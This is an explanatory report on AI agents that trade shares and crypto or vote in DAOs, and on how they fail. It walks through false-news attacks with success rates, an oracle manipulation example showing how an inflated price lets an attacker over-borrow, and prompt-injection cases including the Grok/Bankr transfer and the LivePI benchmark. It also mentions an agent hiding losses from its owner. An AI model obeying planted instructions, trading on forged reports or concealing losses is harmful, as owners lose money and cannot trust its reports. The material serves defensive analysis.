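# AI agents in trading and DAO governance: how they work and how they fail

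## What economically active AI agents are and why their errors are costly

An AI agent is a system in which a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) chooses actions and carries them out through software tools, with little or no human approval of each step. It becomes economically active when those tools give it access to money through a brokerage account, a cryptocurrency account, a payment card, or a vote over a shared fund. In the spring of 2026, the retail brokers Moomoo and Robinhood began letting ordinary customers give agents this access.

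### Where agents handle money

A trading agent decides on or places orders to buy and sell assets. Its owner is often an amateur who rents a general-purpose model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's Codex, and connects it to a broker. In a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times, Colin Edsman, a hairstylist and stay-at-home father, described running a group of Claude agents round the clock from the laptop on his kitchen table. One scans the market for promising shares and funds, another reviews the open positions before each day's close, and a third writes a weekly performance report.

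Other trading agents work on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly and no bank administers. An account there is a wallet, and a secret number called the private key authorises payments from it. For an ordinary wallet, the network checks only that the right key signed, so anyone who has the key can spend the money, including a thief or a program. *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026) describes the typical autonomous agent as controlling its own wallet, which it can use to swap tokens or lend money. Much of this activity passes through smart contracts, which are programs on the blockchain that hold assets and run as written once someone calls them. A lending service can consist of a smart contract that takes deposits and pays out loans by formula, without anyone reviewing unusual requests.

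Smart contracts also make possible the decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, whose members vote on matters such as grants from a common treasury or the fees of a lending service. Smart contracts count or execute the votes, and members usually get their votes by holding a tradable token. An AI system can summarise the proposals, recommend a vote, or cast one itself. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how agents and blockchains interact, places voting at the deepest level of participation, beyond auditing code and validating transactions, because votes shape how the system develops. A bad vote can affect more people than a trading agent's bad order, because it can spend every member's money and not just that of the agent's owner.

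A long-running copilot assists a person or organisation over days or weeks and keeps records between sessions. Some copilots can now pay for things. When it announced its agent products, Robinhood (2026) offered a virtual credit card for agents and suggested using it to buy a pair of trainers once the price drops below $300, book a sought-after restaurant when a table comes free, or work through a small firm's order list. The sums are small, but the purchase may come weeks after the instruction, when the owner has forgotten it or no longer wants the item.

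### One decision, from reading to recording

An owner might tell a trading agent to buy up to $500 of a chip maker's shares after a good earnings report, and to sell if the reason for buying disappears. A timer or a news alert starts the cycle. The program around the model gathers the current price, the headlines, the company's latest release, and the account balance for the agent to read. Because a language model by itself keeps nothing from one call to the next, the program also stores notes in a file or database and adds the relevant ones to what the agent reads, for example that it bought four shares on Tuesday, and why.

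The model receives all this as one long text, together with the owner's instructions, and produces text in reply. If the reply contains a tool request, such as one to sell four shares of a particular stock at the market price, the program passes it on and the broker executes it like any other order. Robinhood handles this exchange through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets AI systems request data or actions from outside services within defined permissions. Finally, the program writes the outcome into the record. If that entry is wrong, the next decision relies on incorrect information about the owner's holdings.

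Dean Ahrens, a 19-year-old investor in the same Wall Street Journal article, runs a real version of this cycle. His agent searches options trading data for large, aggressive purchases that probably come from institutions, scores them on several factors, checks the best candidate against a list of criteria, and buys. He said his account had grown from $3,000 to $8,000 in a few months. One of his trades, in options on the chip maker Micron, returned over 500 per cent. However, a few months of one person's trading is too little evidence to tell skill from luck.

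Academic designs tend to divide the work further. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reviews 15 of them and describes the common pattern as a small firm of language models, with analysts, researchers, a manager and a trader, where one role's output becomes another's input.

Computer trading is much older than AI agents, and professional firms have long had programs that trade within milliseconds. A rule-based program follows conditions written in advance, such as "if the price falls 5 per cent below its 20-day average, buy 100 shares." Given the same numbers, it places the same order, and its owner can check beforehand what it will do. A programmer could not write "sell if the reason for buying disappears" as such a rule without first defining what counts as disappearing, but a language model will turn the instruction into an order without that definition. This flexibility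 makes language models attractive, but Xia and colleagues write that each generation of blockchain automation has been able to do more and has been harder to verify. Engineers can formally verify a rule-based bot against its specification, but with present methods they cannot do so even for a small language model of 13 billion parameters.

The line between agents and fixed-rule trading programs is less sharp in practice. An agent can devise a fixed rule, test it on past prices and leave it running, which is close to one of the uses Robinhood suggested at launch. Any count of "trades made by AI" therefore depends a good deal on whether it includes trades made by such rules.

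### Robustness failures and alignment failures

A robustness failure is harm that occurs because an agent handles unusual, faulty or hostile conditions badly. For example, a trading agent might sell everything because of a forged headline. It is pursuing its owner's goal, but on evidence it should not have trusted. An alignment failure is harm that occurs because an agent pursues something other than what its owner wants or the rules allow. For example, an agent told to raise returns might take risks its owner would never have accepted, or leave a loss out of its weekly report. The two failures need different remedies, because better news sources help against forged headlines but don't stop an agent from concealing losses.

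Bankers and journalists tend to use the word "rogue" for both kinds of failure. *Charles Schwab, JPMorgan Restrict Third-Party AI Agents Over Security Risk* (Pan, 2026) describes a rogue agent as one that acts outside the boundaries its user or developer intended, which covers both an agent under an attacker's control and one that overreaches unprompted. An agent under an attacker's control can look misaligned from outside because it is working against its owner, but the cause is hostile input, so under the definitions above it is a robustness failure.

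### The scale in late 2026

Robinhood has published the most figures. On 27 May 2026, the company announced that customers could direct agents to trade shares from an account separate from their main portfolio, according to Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026). Options trading followed soon after. Customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts by early July, according to The Information, and Wang and Saxena report that Robinhood counted more than 150,000 by September. At its September product event, the company built agents into its own app, so customers no longer need an outside tool.

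The amount of money involved is still small. In 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese-language transcript of the October earnings call, chief executive Vlad Tenev says agent accounts hold over $250 million. He noted that these accounts start empty, so customers have to move money into them deliberately. Robinhood's October operating data (2026) show $383 billion in total platform assets and 28.9 million funded customers. Agents had access to less than 0.1% of those assets, and even if every agent account belonged to a different person, only about one customer in 190 had one. The average balance was about $1,700, or less if the number of accounts kept growing after September. These small balances fit what a Robinhood vice president told The Information in July, which was that customers were mostly experimenting. Some set agents against each other or against themselves to compare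 results, and some appeared to use the accounts mainly for research.

Webull and Moomoo also let customers connect agents, and Moomoo has done so since April. Neil McDonald, Moomoo's US chief executive, estimated in the Hindustan Times article that agents could execute about 20 per cent of the broker's trading volume by the end of the year. The forecast covers only Moomoo, and McDonald has a commercial interest in the service. It can be consistent with Robinhood's small balances, because volume counts every purchase and sale, so an agent that trades all day can produce a lot of volume from very little money.

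Larger institutions are holding back. Charles Schwab, with $13.3 trillion in client assets (more than 50,000 times the amount in Robinhood's agent accounts), blocks unauthorised agents that try to log in on behalf of clients. It plans a controlled connection that might let outside models read balances or research but not move money. JPMorgan Chase also restricts which outside agents it admits, Pan reports. In November, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) found that professional traders expected the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while. They have an obvious interest in that view, but it is consistent with the market in late 2026, when agentic trading is a retail product with many curious users and small stakes.

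No comparable count exists for cryptocurrency. Wu finds that most agent activity on blockchains takes place on Ethereum and the networks built on top of it, largely in stablecoins (tokens whose issuers tie their value to a currency such as the dollar). However, Wu says the amount of this activity still needs independent measurement. Xia and colleagues repeat a market valuation of $8.6 billion for blockchain-based AI agents in December 2024, which doesn't show how many trades the agents made.

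### Why errors cost more here

Somebody usually has time to notice a chatbot's wrong answer before anything happens, but not an agent's mistaken payment from a wallet. Wu writes that there is "no undo button" and that if the agent makes a mistake the funds are gone, as happened when an agent called Lobstar Wilde sent its tokens to a stranger. Smart contracts, like wallets, carry out instructions exactly as given, including mistaken ones. Xia and colleagues cite a case at the lending service Moonwell, where somebody misconfigured an oracle, a service that supplies outside data such as prices to smart contracts, and the error cost $1.78 million. The code's history shows that an AI tool had a part in the affected component, but Moonwell did not blame AI-written code in its account of the incident, so the case is evidence about smart contracts more than about AI.

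Some errors are easier to reverse than others. A cardholder can dispute a purchase, but someone who regrets a share sale can only buy the shares back at the current price. Human traders also make irreversible mistakes, and a person who pastes the wrong wallet address loses the money just as an agent would. But a person can recheck the address before signing, and delegating to an agent removes that chance unless the owner asks to approve each payment.

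Unlike human traders, agents also keep acting when nobody is watching. Robinhood warns in its launch terms that agent strategies may move quickly and "may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time". Blockchain markets never close, and Robinhood has announced round-the-clock share trading for the end of 2026, so an error that starts overnight can repeat for hours. The owner may also be unable to stop the agent. When a failure at Amazon's cloud service took down Coinbase, Robinhood and other platforms in October 2025, the underlying blockchains kept running, as Wu notes. An agent with its own wallet, hosted elsewhere, could have kept trading through such an outage while its owner was locked out. Nobody has documented a loss of that kind. Rule-based programs also run unattended, but their range of possible actions is narrower and known in advance.

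Agents also affect one another, as trading programs did before language models existed. In the "quant meltdown" of 2007, a number of computer-driven funds held similar positions and rushed to sell them at the same time. In the Flash Crash of 2010, small reactions by trading programs cascaded until nearly a trillion dollars had briefly vanished, according to Wang and Saxena. Human investors also herd, but there is reason to expect more herding from agents because many of them run on a handful of models and read the same public data. A National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, cited in the Wall Street Journal article, found that AI models asked for a general investment strategy recommended concentrated portfolios, highly valued stocks and the companies with the most press coverage.

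Copilots could produce a similar effect outside the stock market. In September 2026 Torsten Sløk, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, warned of an "agentic bank run", in which household assistants move cash from checking accounts that pay about 0.1 per cent into accounts that pay between 3.3 and 5 per cent, and banks lose the cheap deposits from which they lend. Charlie Scharf, head of Wells Fargo, called the idea "completely overdone", because high-rate accounts have existed for a long time and anyone can switch online. Pan reports both views of what is still a forecast. Scharf is right that the opportunity is old, but he leaves out inertia, which keeps people from switching and wouldn't stop an assistant that compares rates every morning.

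Someone who causes an error in a market can often profit from it directly. In 2000 a fake press release about Emulex, a maker of computer equipment, cost the company $2.2 billion in market value in 16 minutes. Anyone who had sold the shares short (borrowed and sold them in the hope of buying them back for less) could have profited immediately. Such an attacker does not need to steal a password or break into an account, only to get others to make a bad trade. People are vulnerable too, since the hoax worked long before language models existed. But the chance of direct profit gives attackers a reason to study trading agents that they do not have for, say, a homework helper.

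The false release reached the market because anyone can try to put text in front of investors. Agents read at least as widely as people do, and users can set them to follow the president's social media posts for trading signals. In a DAO, proposals come from members whom the other members may know only by a wallet address. Human traders use the same public sources and are sometimes fooled, but a trader who has doubts can call the company or wait to see what colleagues think. An agent has only the text and whatever checks its builder supplied. An attacker can also rent the model that the agents use and privately test different wordings until one triggers a sale, which wouldn't be possible with a human trader.

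## False news and false prices as inputs to a trade

### How a report becomes an order

A trading agent's context, the text the model reads before it answers, can include news reports, social media posts, company filings and sometimes analysts' commentary, often in shortened form. Usually nothing checks whether these items are true before the model reads them. A sentence from a news agency looks much like one from an anonymous account, so unless the program labels each item with its source, the model has little but the wording to judge it by.

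Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, write the decision as a function of market data and text:

π(m, x) = (a, q, tp, sl)

The agent is π. It takes in market data m, such as prices, volumes and indicators computed from them, together with the text x. It returns an action a (buy, sell or hold), a number of shares q, and two prices, tp and sl, at which to take a profit or cut a loss. An attacker who can only post in public has no access to m or to the agent's instructions, but can add a false item f to the text. The attack succeeds if the action or the number of shares changes:

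π(m, x + f) ≠ π(m, x)

The attack success rate is the share of runs in which this happens.

Information injection is the planting of false evidence, which the agent then acts on as its owner instructed. It differs from prompt injection, in which the agent mistakes planted text for an instruction. Suppose an owner tells an agent to sell a company's shares when its leaders are in serious trouble. The model may ignore a planted post telling it to forget its rules, because the post conflicts with the owner's request. But a false report that the chief executive is under arrest contains no order, and the agent sells because the owner told it to sell in that situation. An audit of whether the agent followed its instructions would therefore find nothing wrong.

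In April 2013, a group called the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Associated Press Twitter account and falsely posted that explosions at the White House had injured the president. The post caused the S&P 500 index of US shares to lose an estimated $136 billion in value within three minutes.

### Fabricated news against planted instructions

To compare the two kinds of attack, Wang and Saxena wrote a 130-line trading agent that uses GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model. The agent follows price trends, makes each decision in a single call to the model, and has no tools. They tested it on 15 US stocks, with 3,750 runs using false information and 3,000 using planted instructions. Further tests brought the total to about 10,000 decisions, all on historical prices and without real money.

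False information changed the agent's decision in 62% of runs, while planted instructions changed it in 14%. Chance doesn't explain the gap, because the agent never changed its decision in 150 repeat runs with nothing planted. The comparison slightly understates the effect of planted instructions, since a quarter of them tried to misuse tools that this agent lacks. Excluding those, the rate for planted instructions is 16%.

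Invented events succeeded most often, in 79% of runs. Fake panels of technical indicators succeeded in 65%, and claims presented as the shared view of several sources in 62%. Vague claims that sentiment about a stock had changed succeeded in 51%, more than twice the rate of the most successful type of planted instruction. Two short reports of wrongdoing by senior executives changed the decision on all 15 stocks in every run, though with so few stocks, the 95% confidence interval for that result runs from 78% to 100%.

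These rates depend heavily on the set-up. AutoRedTrader, which Wang and Saxena cite, generates financial misinformation and refines it using the victim's responses. Its reported success rate on Bitcoin data is only about 27%. The low figure for planted instructions also applies only to an agent that can do nothing except name a trade.

False news can change an agent's decisions without losing the owner money. In a two-month replay on six stocks, with $10,000 of the owner's money and $10,000 of borrowing, a single false report made little difference to the final balance. Repeated false good news left the accounts $1,309 better off on average, mostly because one stock, Micron, rose strongly. Repeated false bad news left them $309 worse off. The attacker chose the direction of the trades, but whether the owner gained or lost depended on the market. Each false buy signal still committed about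 $16,000 of the $20,000 available, so the owner carried a risk that had nothing to do with the strategy. *TradeTrap* (2025), a set of tests that alters several parts of a trading agent, also found lower risk-adjusted returns under fake news.

### Which false reports succeed

How often a false report succeeded depended on its subject. In 990 runs built around realistic events, false reports about regulators succeeded in 67% of cases and those about company leadership or insider dealing in 64%, but general market chatter succeeded in only 26%. Success rates also varied widely within these groups. A rumour about export controls succeeded in 87% of cases, while a report of an investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, succeeded in 29%. When a false report changed the agent's decision, the agent moved in the intended direction 87% of the time. In most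 of the remaining cases, the attacker wanted a sale but the agent cancelled a planned purchase instead.

False good news succeeded more often than false bad news. An invented report of better-than-expected profits succeeded in 71% of runs, compared with 22% for an invented report of disappointing profits. Wang and Saxena attribute the difference to the agent's starting position, since an agent that owns no shares can respond to good news by buying but often has nothing to change when the news is bad.

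Whether an attack works also depends on what the agent was already planning to do. A fake indicator panel succeeded in 91% of runs when the agent was about to hold and in 12% when it was about to buy. An agent about to hold had no reason to trade until the panel supplied one, while an agent about to buy had real indicators in the same context that supported the purchase and contradicted the panel. Invented events worked in both situations, and reversed a planned purchase every time.

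This comparison has a weakness, because each stock had only one planned decision on the test date. The ten stocks the agent meant to hold also differ from the five it meant to buy in other ways, such as industry and size. Attacks succeeded in 87% of runs on Amazon but 34% on Microsoft, although the agent meant to hold both. The attacks had no effect on agents that already owned a stock, but only because those agents were going to sell it anyway, so this result is not evidence of resistance.

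Wang and Saxena tested different wordings of a false report of an arrest. The original succeeded every time, but the success rate fell to zero when they removed either the attribution to an authority or the signs of urgency, even though the claim was the same. Adding a phrase that marked the report as unconfirmed cut success by 60 to 80%. If this holds generally, the agent reacts more to the style of breaking news than to its content. But the evidence is thin, because they tested each report on a single stock, with five runs per wording. They also cite a study of forecasting models in which the claimed publisher made no difference.

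Without being told to, the agent usually ignored false reports about companies other than the one it was considering. These reports changed its decision only 7% of the time, and most of those cases involved companies in related businesses. An attacker therefore has to write a separate post for each target, which is easy to do.

On three stocks, one invented report succeeded in every run even when it appeared among 240 other headlines. But those headlines were general market commentary, and none contradicted the report. A real feed might soon carry a denial from the company, and Wang and Saxena leave that case to future work.

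### Larger models and teams of models

Using a larger model helps only partly. When Wang and Saxena replayed five of the strongest attacks on five stocks, their success rate fell from 65% with GPT-4o-mini to 44% with the larger GPT-4o. GPT-4o ignored the fake indicator panels and the fake agreement between sources, both of which clashed with real data in its context. It still acted on invented events in 93% of runs, because nothing in the context could contradict them.

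GPT-5, a model that reasons at length before answering, did no better overall, at 45%. It ignored the invented arrest on the two stocks where it had no position, but often reversed its decision on three stocks it already held in response to the same report. The fake indicator panel also misled it in 60% of runs, though it had never misled GPT-4o. These figures are rough because each combination was run only three times, but they don't suggest that a stronger model solves the problem.

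A test can miss a model's weakness to false news because of how it presents the attacks. In most of the experiments, the false item came at the end of the text in a block marked as adversarial, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never acted on it. When Wang and Saxena put the same items at the top of the feed as ordinary headlines, it changed its decision in 46% of runs. The other three models in this comparison, two from OpenAI and one from Google, changed theirs in 60% to 72% of runs. These rates overstate the effect of an average false report, because they come from 12 event reports chosen for having worked best on GPT-4o-mini.

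Dividing the work among several models helps only in some arrangements. In one design, three analysts look at company fundamentals, price patterns and market mood, a fourth model combines their assessments, and a trader acts on the summary. The false story's success rate was 9% in this design, against 75% with a single model under the same conditions. It was 28% in a chain where a news analyst reports to a risk reviewer, who reports to the trader. When three analysts debated for two rounds before the trader decided, it was 74%, about the same as with a single model. The debate made one false item look like a consensus, whereas the combining step produced a cautious summary that the trader did not act on. The false story appeared in some intermediate model's output in every run, even in the designs that resisted it.

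Wang and Saxena tested an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, so their results may not apply to the agents people use. They defend the choice on the grounds that retail users need cheap models and that news loses its value within seconds or minutes. The second reason is weak because their agent works from daily prices. The first is doubtful because they note in their own September paper that TradingAgents, the most widely used academic design, now runs on GPT-6 Sol by default. The figure of 62% is best taken as an estimate for a cheap agent that decides in one call. Invented events also worked on other models, but Wang and Saxena measured the gap between false news and planted instructions only on GPT-4o-mini.

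### Four real hoaxes, replayed

In the September paper, Wang and Saxena tested newer models on real hoaxes. They gave GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash a position of 300 shares, recent prices, and one of four hoaxes attributed to its original source. Each model had to reply with a single order. The hoaxes were the Emulex press release of 2000, the AP tweet of 2013, a tweet from a fake Eli Lilly account in 2022, and a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon in 2023. The table gives the share of decisions in which each model sold. The AP figures are for a version of the tweet that says "the President" instead of Barack Obama's name.

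| Hoax | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex press release | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AP tweet | under 4% | 99% | 96% |
| Eli Lilly tweet | 0% | 25% | 97% |
| Pentagon report | under 4% | 99% | 90% |

With Obama's name left in, Gemini sold in 28% of decisions. In 98 of the 116 replies where it didn't sell, it mentioned the 2013 hack or called the item a hoax. Changing the name raised its selling to 96%, so Gemini seems to have recognised a famous incident from its training data rather than judged whether the claim was plausible. Anyone who tests an agent on well-known hoaxes will therefore overestimate how well it would handle a new one.

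Luna was more careful. It held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions on the AP tweet and the Pentagon report, nearly always citing the need for confirmation. But it sold every time on the Emulex release, which looked like an official company statement. It also sold in 77% of cases on an unsourced one-line report that the SEC was investigating the company, compared with 100% for the other two models.

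This last result seems to conflict with the October finding that a false report loses its influence without a named source. The models, prompts and starting positions differed. The September agents owned shares they could sell, while the October agent mostly had none. Until someone varies these factors together, it would be unwise to rely on an agent to disregard unsourced claims. The September decisions can also affect more than one account, since hundreds of simulated agents following them were enough to crash a simulated market.

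### False prices

All of these experiments falsified the text but not the market data. Retail customers get share prices from a broker, and those prices are hard to fake. But on a blockchain, the price may come from a market so small that one purchase can move it.

A smart contract cannot look up a price by itself, so it relies on an oracle. In a lending pool, a borrower deposits tokens as collateral and may borrow up to a fixed share of their value. If the oracle reports too high a price for the collateral, the contract lends too much. The borrower then has no reason to repay, and the pool cannot force repayment. *A theory of Lending Protocols in DeFi* (2025) formalizes the attack as a sequence in which the attacker pushes the price up with a trade, deals with the lending pool at the false price, and then restores the original price with a reverse trade. The paper also shows that an attacker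 can use a false price to make another borrower's collateral look insufficient and then seize it.

This happened to YieldBlox, a lending pool run by a DAO on the Stellar blockchain, on 22 February 2026. The pool accepted a token called USTRY as collateral. According to the security firm Halborn, the token's only market maker (a trader who continuously offers to buy and sell) had withdrawn, and nobody had traded it in the previous 15 minutes. The oracle, Reflector, reported an average of recent prices weighted by trading volume. With no other trades to average, a single purchase raised the reported price about a hundredfold. Blockaid, which helped contain the attack, says in *73% Quarantined* that the attacker borrowed about $10.2 million against the inflated collateral. Rekt's *Yieldblox* puts the loss at $10.97 million.

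A simplified example shows why the missing trades mattered. The volume-weighted average price is the total paid divided by the number of tokens traded. Suppose 10,000 tokens have changed hands at $1 each, and an attacker then buys 10 tokens at $100 each. The average is $11,000 divided by 10,010 tokens, or about $1.10. If nobody else has traded, the average is $1,000 divided by 10 tokens, or $100.

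Suppose the attacker deposits 100,000 of these tokens, really worth $100,000, and the pool lends up to 75% of the collateral's value. The attacker could borrow only $75,000 at the true price, but can borrow $7.5 million at the false one. If the attacker borrows the full amount and never repays it, the pool keeps tokens worth $100,000 and loses $7.4 million.

No AI agent is reported to have been involved in the YieldBlox case. The contract approved the loan by formula, and Halborn describes the incident as a classic oracle manipulation. According to the audit firm QuillAudits, Reflector said that nobody had breached its systems and that it had reported a real market price. The operators promised to compensate depositors in full.

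Other oracle failures involve AI as a possible aid to attackers or programmers, not as an agent that traded on a false price. In July 2026, an attacker took about $9 million from Bonzo Lend through a faulty oracle made by Supra. Supra's chief executive blamed "AI-assisted hacking" for finding the flaw, but he had a reason to present it as hard to detect. Protos' *Supra patched oracle on 11 other chains before $9M Hedera exploit* reports an outside analysis showing that Supra had already fixed the flaw elsewhere. The Moonwell error of February 2026 involved code that an AI tool had helped write. The oracle priced a token at $1.12 when it was worth about $2,200, as Protos reported in *Moonwell's latest $9M attack marks four incidents in a year*.

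Such an agent would have difficulty detecting the problem. GPT-4o rejected fake indicator panels because the real figures were also in its context. If the price feed is wrong, the indicators computed from it are wrong in the same way, and the model has nothing to compare them with unless its builder supplies a price from another market.

### What the defences cost

A filter that blocks news items with suspicious wording takes few resources to run but is unpromising. A false report of an arrest can use the same words as a true one, so the filter must treat them alike. It can block more false reports only by blocking more true ones. Wang and Saxena therefore propose that developers measure every defence by how many attacks still succeed and how much genuine news it blocks. They describe a protocol for this but do not report testing any new defence with it.

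The same reasoning applies to the team of analysts that cut the success rate to 9%. Its trader received a cautious summary of a false report and did nothing. It would probably also do nothing if a true report used the same words. Wang and Saxena measured a false-alarm rate of about zero for this design, but they used feeds without dramatic news, in which only one stock in eight produced a trade. It is unknown how often the design would miss a real event.

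A second source gives an agent information that the first report cannot, but it must be independent, because an attacker can post from several accounts and one outlet may copy another. Fake agreement between sources fooled the GPT-4o-mini agent in 62% of runs. Wang and Saxena assume in their simulated market that no second source confirms the false headline, so the simulation does not test how well an agent could recognise real confirmation. None of the 15 academic designs they reviewed both records where an item came from and requires a second source.

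This check delays the trade. The Emulex hoax did its damage in 16 minutes, and the AP tweet in three. An agent that waits 15 minutes for confirmation avoids selling on many hoaxes, but when bad news is true, it may sell only after most of the fall. If acting on a false report costs 5% of the position and waiting on a true one costs 2%, waiting is worthwhile when more than about 29% of such reports are false. A short delay costs less for an investor who plans to hold for years, so the threshold is lower. Some agents are slow whether or not they check reports. The fastest version of TradingAgents that Wang and Saxena timed took over four minutes per decision.

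Provenance, a record of who published an item and through which channel, helps against anonymous posts. It would have helped less against the four hoaxes, which came through a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press-release service. An agent that checked only the source label would probably have accepted all four. A stricter agent could act only on documents the company has filed with the regulator, but it would miss every true story that breaks in the press first, and companies can also lie in signed filings.

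If the size of a trade is limited, the agent doesn't have to decide whether a report is true. With a limit of 5% of its buying power per unconfirmed report, the agent in the October experiment would have committed $1,000 to a trade based on a false report instead of $16,000. It would also earn less from true reports it acted on early. This seems a sensible compromise for most retail owners, who have little chance of beating professional firms to the news anyway.

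Oracles need similar checks, because here too an authentic source can deliver a misleading figure. In July 2026, an attacker compromised the systems that supplied prices to the trading platform Ostium, passed off false price reports as valid, and took $23.75 million, according to SC Media's *Ostium trading platform loses $23.75 million in off-chain exploit* (2026). Protecting the source of the data addresses that kind of attack. In *A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi*, Xiong, Liu and Li (2026) propose secure hardware at the source as part of a wider scheme, and report that their method cut the price error caused by attacks from 55.56% to under 5% in experiments.

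Secure hardware alone would not have protected YieldBlox, because the trade was real and the oracle reported it correctly. A rule that ignores prices based on too few trades would have helped, but it would also block new loans whenever the market goes quiet. Deeper markets make the attack more expensive but don't rule it out. Protos reports that in August 2026 an attacker spent $7 million driving up a token's price on Moonwell, lost an estimated $3.8 million reselling it, and still profited by draining almost $9 million. Oracles can also fail without an attacker. In March, a timestamp error led the lending service Aave to mistakenly sell about $27 million of borrowers' collateral, according to Protos.

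## Hidden instructions and messages passed between agents

Prompt injection, unlike a false report, works only if the model treats an instruction planted in the text it reads as if it came from the agent's owner.

### Why data can act as a command

Older software can keep commands and data apart. When a shop's website looks up a customer in a database, it can send the query and the customer's name separately, so the database never executes anything typed into the name field. Processors can also mark parts of memory as data, which prevents anything stored there from running as code.

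A language model has no equivalent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia, several US universities and elsewhere, explains that trusted instructions and outside text reach the model as one stream of tokens, the word fragments it processes. Developers label parts of the stream, for example as the user's request or the result of a tool, and train the model to give some labels priority over others. But nothing beyond this training enforces the priority, and persistent attackers have repeatedly found ways around it.

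Developers can't simply forbid agents to follow instructions in outside text. Someone who asks an agent to connect to a new exchange wants it to read and follow the exchange's documentation. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) compares this with dynamic code loading, in which a running program fetches and executes more code, a problem that remains difficult in ordinary computing too. Browsers load code with almost every page, but they can usually identify which site a script came from and restrict what it does, safeguards that agents often lack.

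A misread instruction does no financial harm until a program with access to money accepts the model's text as an order and makes a payment. If that program is also an AI agent, both agents can appear to be doing their jobs, since the first writes what somebody asked for and the second carries out what looks like a customer's request. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of agent security, points out that when one agent delegates to another, the user's intentions and the limits of the permission exist only as text. Every agent along the way can alter or misread them.

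### Grok and Bankr in May 2026

Bankr is a service that follows plain-language instructions to trade and transfer cryptocurrency. Users can post these instructions publicly on X. Bankr creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including the account of Grok, xAI's chatbot. Bankr suffered two thefts in May 2026. Some news reports treat them as one, but the cause of the first is much clearer than the cause of the second.

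The first attack took place around 4 May. According to The Insider's Russian-language report *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok*, an attacker published a post that led Grok to reply publicly with a transfer request addressed to Bankr. Bankr treated the reply as a command from the wallet's owner and sent the attacker 3 billion DRB tokens, with estimates of their value ranging from $150,000 to $200,000. The attacker had discovered that Grok's wallet held a membership token that gave it wider transfer rights.

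A statement from Bankr's team, reported in BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, supports this explanation. The team said that a prompt injection had caused Grok to issue the instruction, and that whoever controls an X account controls its wallet. The reply came from Grok's account, so checking the sender's identity would have found nothing wrong. Bankr had no check on whether anyone entitled to the money wanted to send it.

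Bankr had already dealt with this problem once. In March 2025, a user persuaded Grok to hand over about 4 ether (the main currency of the Ethereum blockchain) in trading fees from the same wallet, as Bankless reported, and a Bankr co-founder announced that the service would stop responding to Grok. ForkLog's *Bankr Developers Disable Token Creation for Grok* attributes the block instead to the 17 tokens that users had launched with Grok's help. The developers lost the block when they rewrote the agent, and they added a stricter one only after the theft in May 2026. Bankr said about 80% of the funds had been returned. A group called the DRB Task Force disputes Bankr's account and says the attacker offered to return the money only after the community had obtained their personal details, according to TodayOnChain.

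The second theft came to light on 19 May, when Bankr posted that "an attacker was able to access 14 bankr wallets". Bankr halted transactions and promised to reimburse all losses. The Merkle (2026) estimates the losses at $170,000 or more, but its article also seems to draw on details of the earlier theft, which may have influenced the figure. The Cryptonomist's *Bankr wallet exploit hits 14 wallets* (2026) puts the total at $150,000. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) says that some users reported losing $150,000 from a single wallet, and that nobody had confirmed the total. Three addresses linked to the attacker held $440,000.

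Many reports also blame prompt injection for the second theft. Their source is Yu Xian, founder of the security firm SlowMist, who said the attacker had exploited the trust between Grok and Bankr's bot. He took that explanation from a reply by Bankr's X account. The bot answers users through the same account, so a language model may have written that reply.

Other evidence points towards stolen private keys. Austen Allred, an entrepreneur who lost ether, saw no sign that anyone else had logged in to his Bankr account. Bankr warned of possible malware and told victims to create new wallets on a clean device. That helps against stolen keys, but not against a bot that acts on the wrong messages. It is also unclear how a reply from Grok's account could have authorised payments from other people's wallets. Both thefts are documented, but only the one on 4 May has a confirmed cause, which was prompt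 injection.

### How often planted instructions succeed

*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested OpenClaw, an agent that can use its owner's email, chat accounts, files and wallet. The researchers ran it on a real server with real test accounts and a small balance on the Solana blockchain. Each of the 169 attacks combined a channel with a way of presenting the instruction and one of five goals, such as an unauthorised transfer or a search for wallet credentials. An attack counted as successful only if the planted content influenced the agent and the attacker's goal was achieved. A language model judged this, and the researchers also checked evidence such as transaction records and sent emails. The table shows the attack success rates.

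| Channel (number of attacks) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (169) | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |
| Group chat (15) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Code repository (4) | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Local document (50) | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Email (50) | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Web tutorial (50) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |

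Attacks through group chat succeeded against every model because OpenClaw labelled messages from any group member as the user's own requests, although it labelled tool results separately. The model therefore had no reliable way to tell that a stranger was speaking. The attack worked even from accounts that could not message the agent privately. The 15 attacks covered every goal in WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, and all of them succeeded, so every model made the unauthorised transfer in all three apps. Bankr's software had much the same flaw when it treated Grok's reply as the wallet owner's request.

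A better model can still be vulnerable to attacks through group chat, even if it resists nearly all others. Of the 18 attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, 15 came through group chat. In the other channels, it failed in only 3 of 154 cases, or about 2%.

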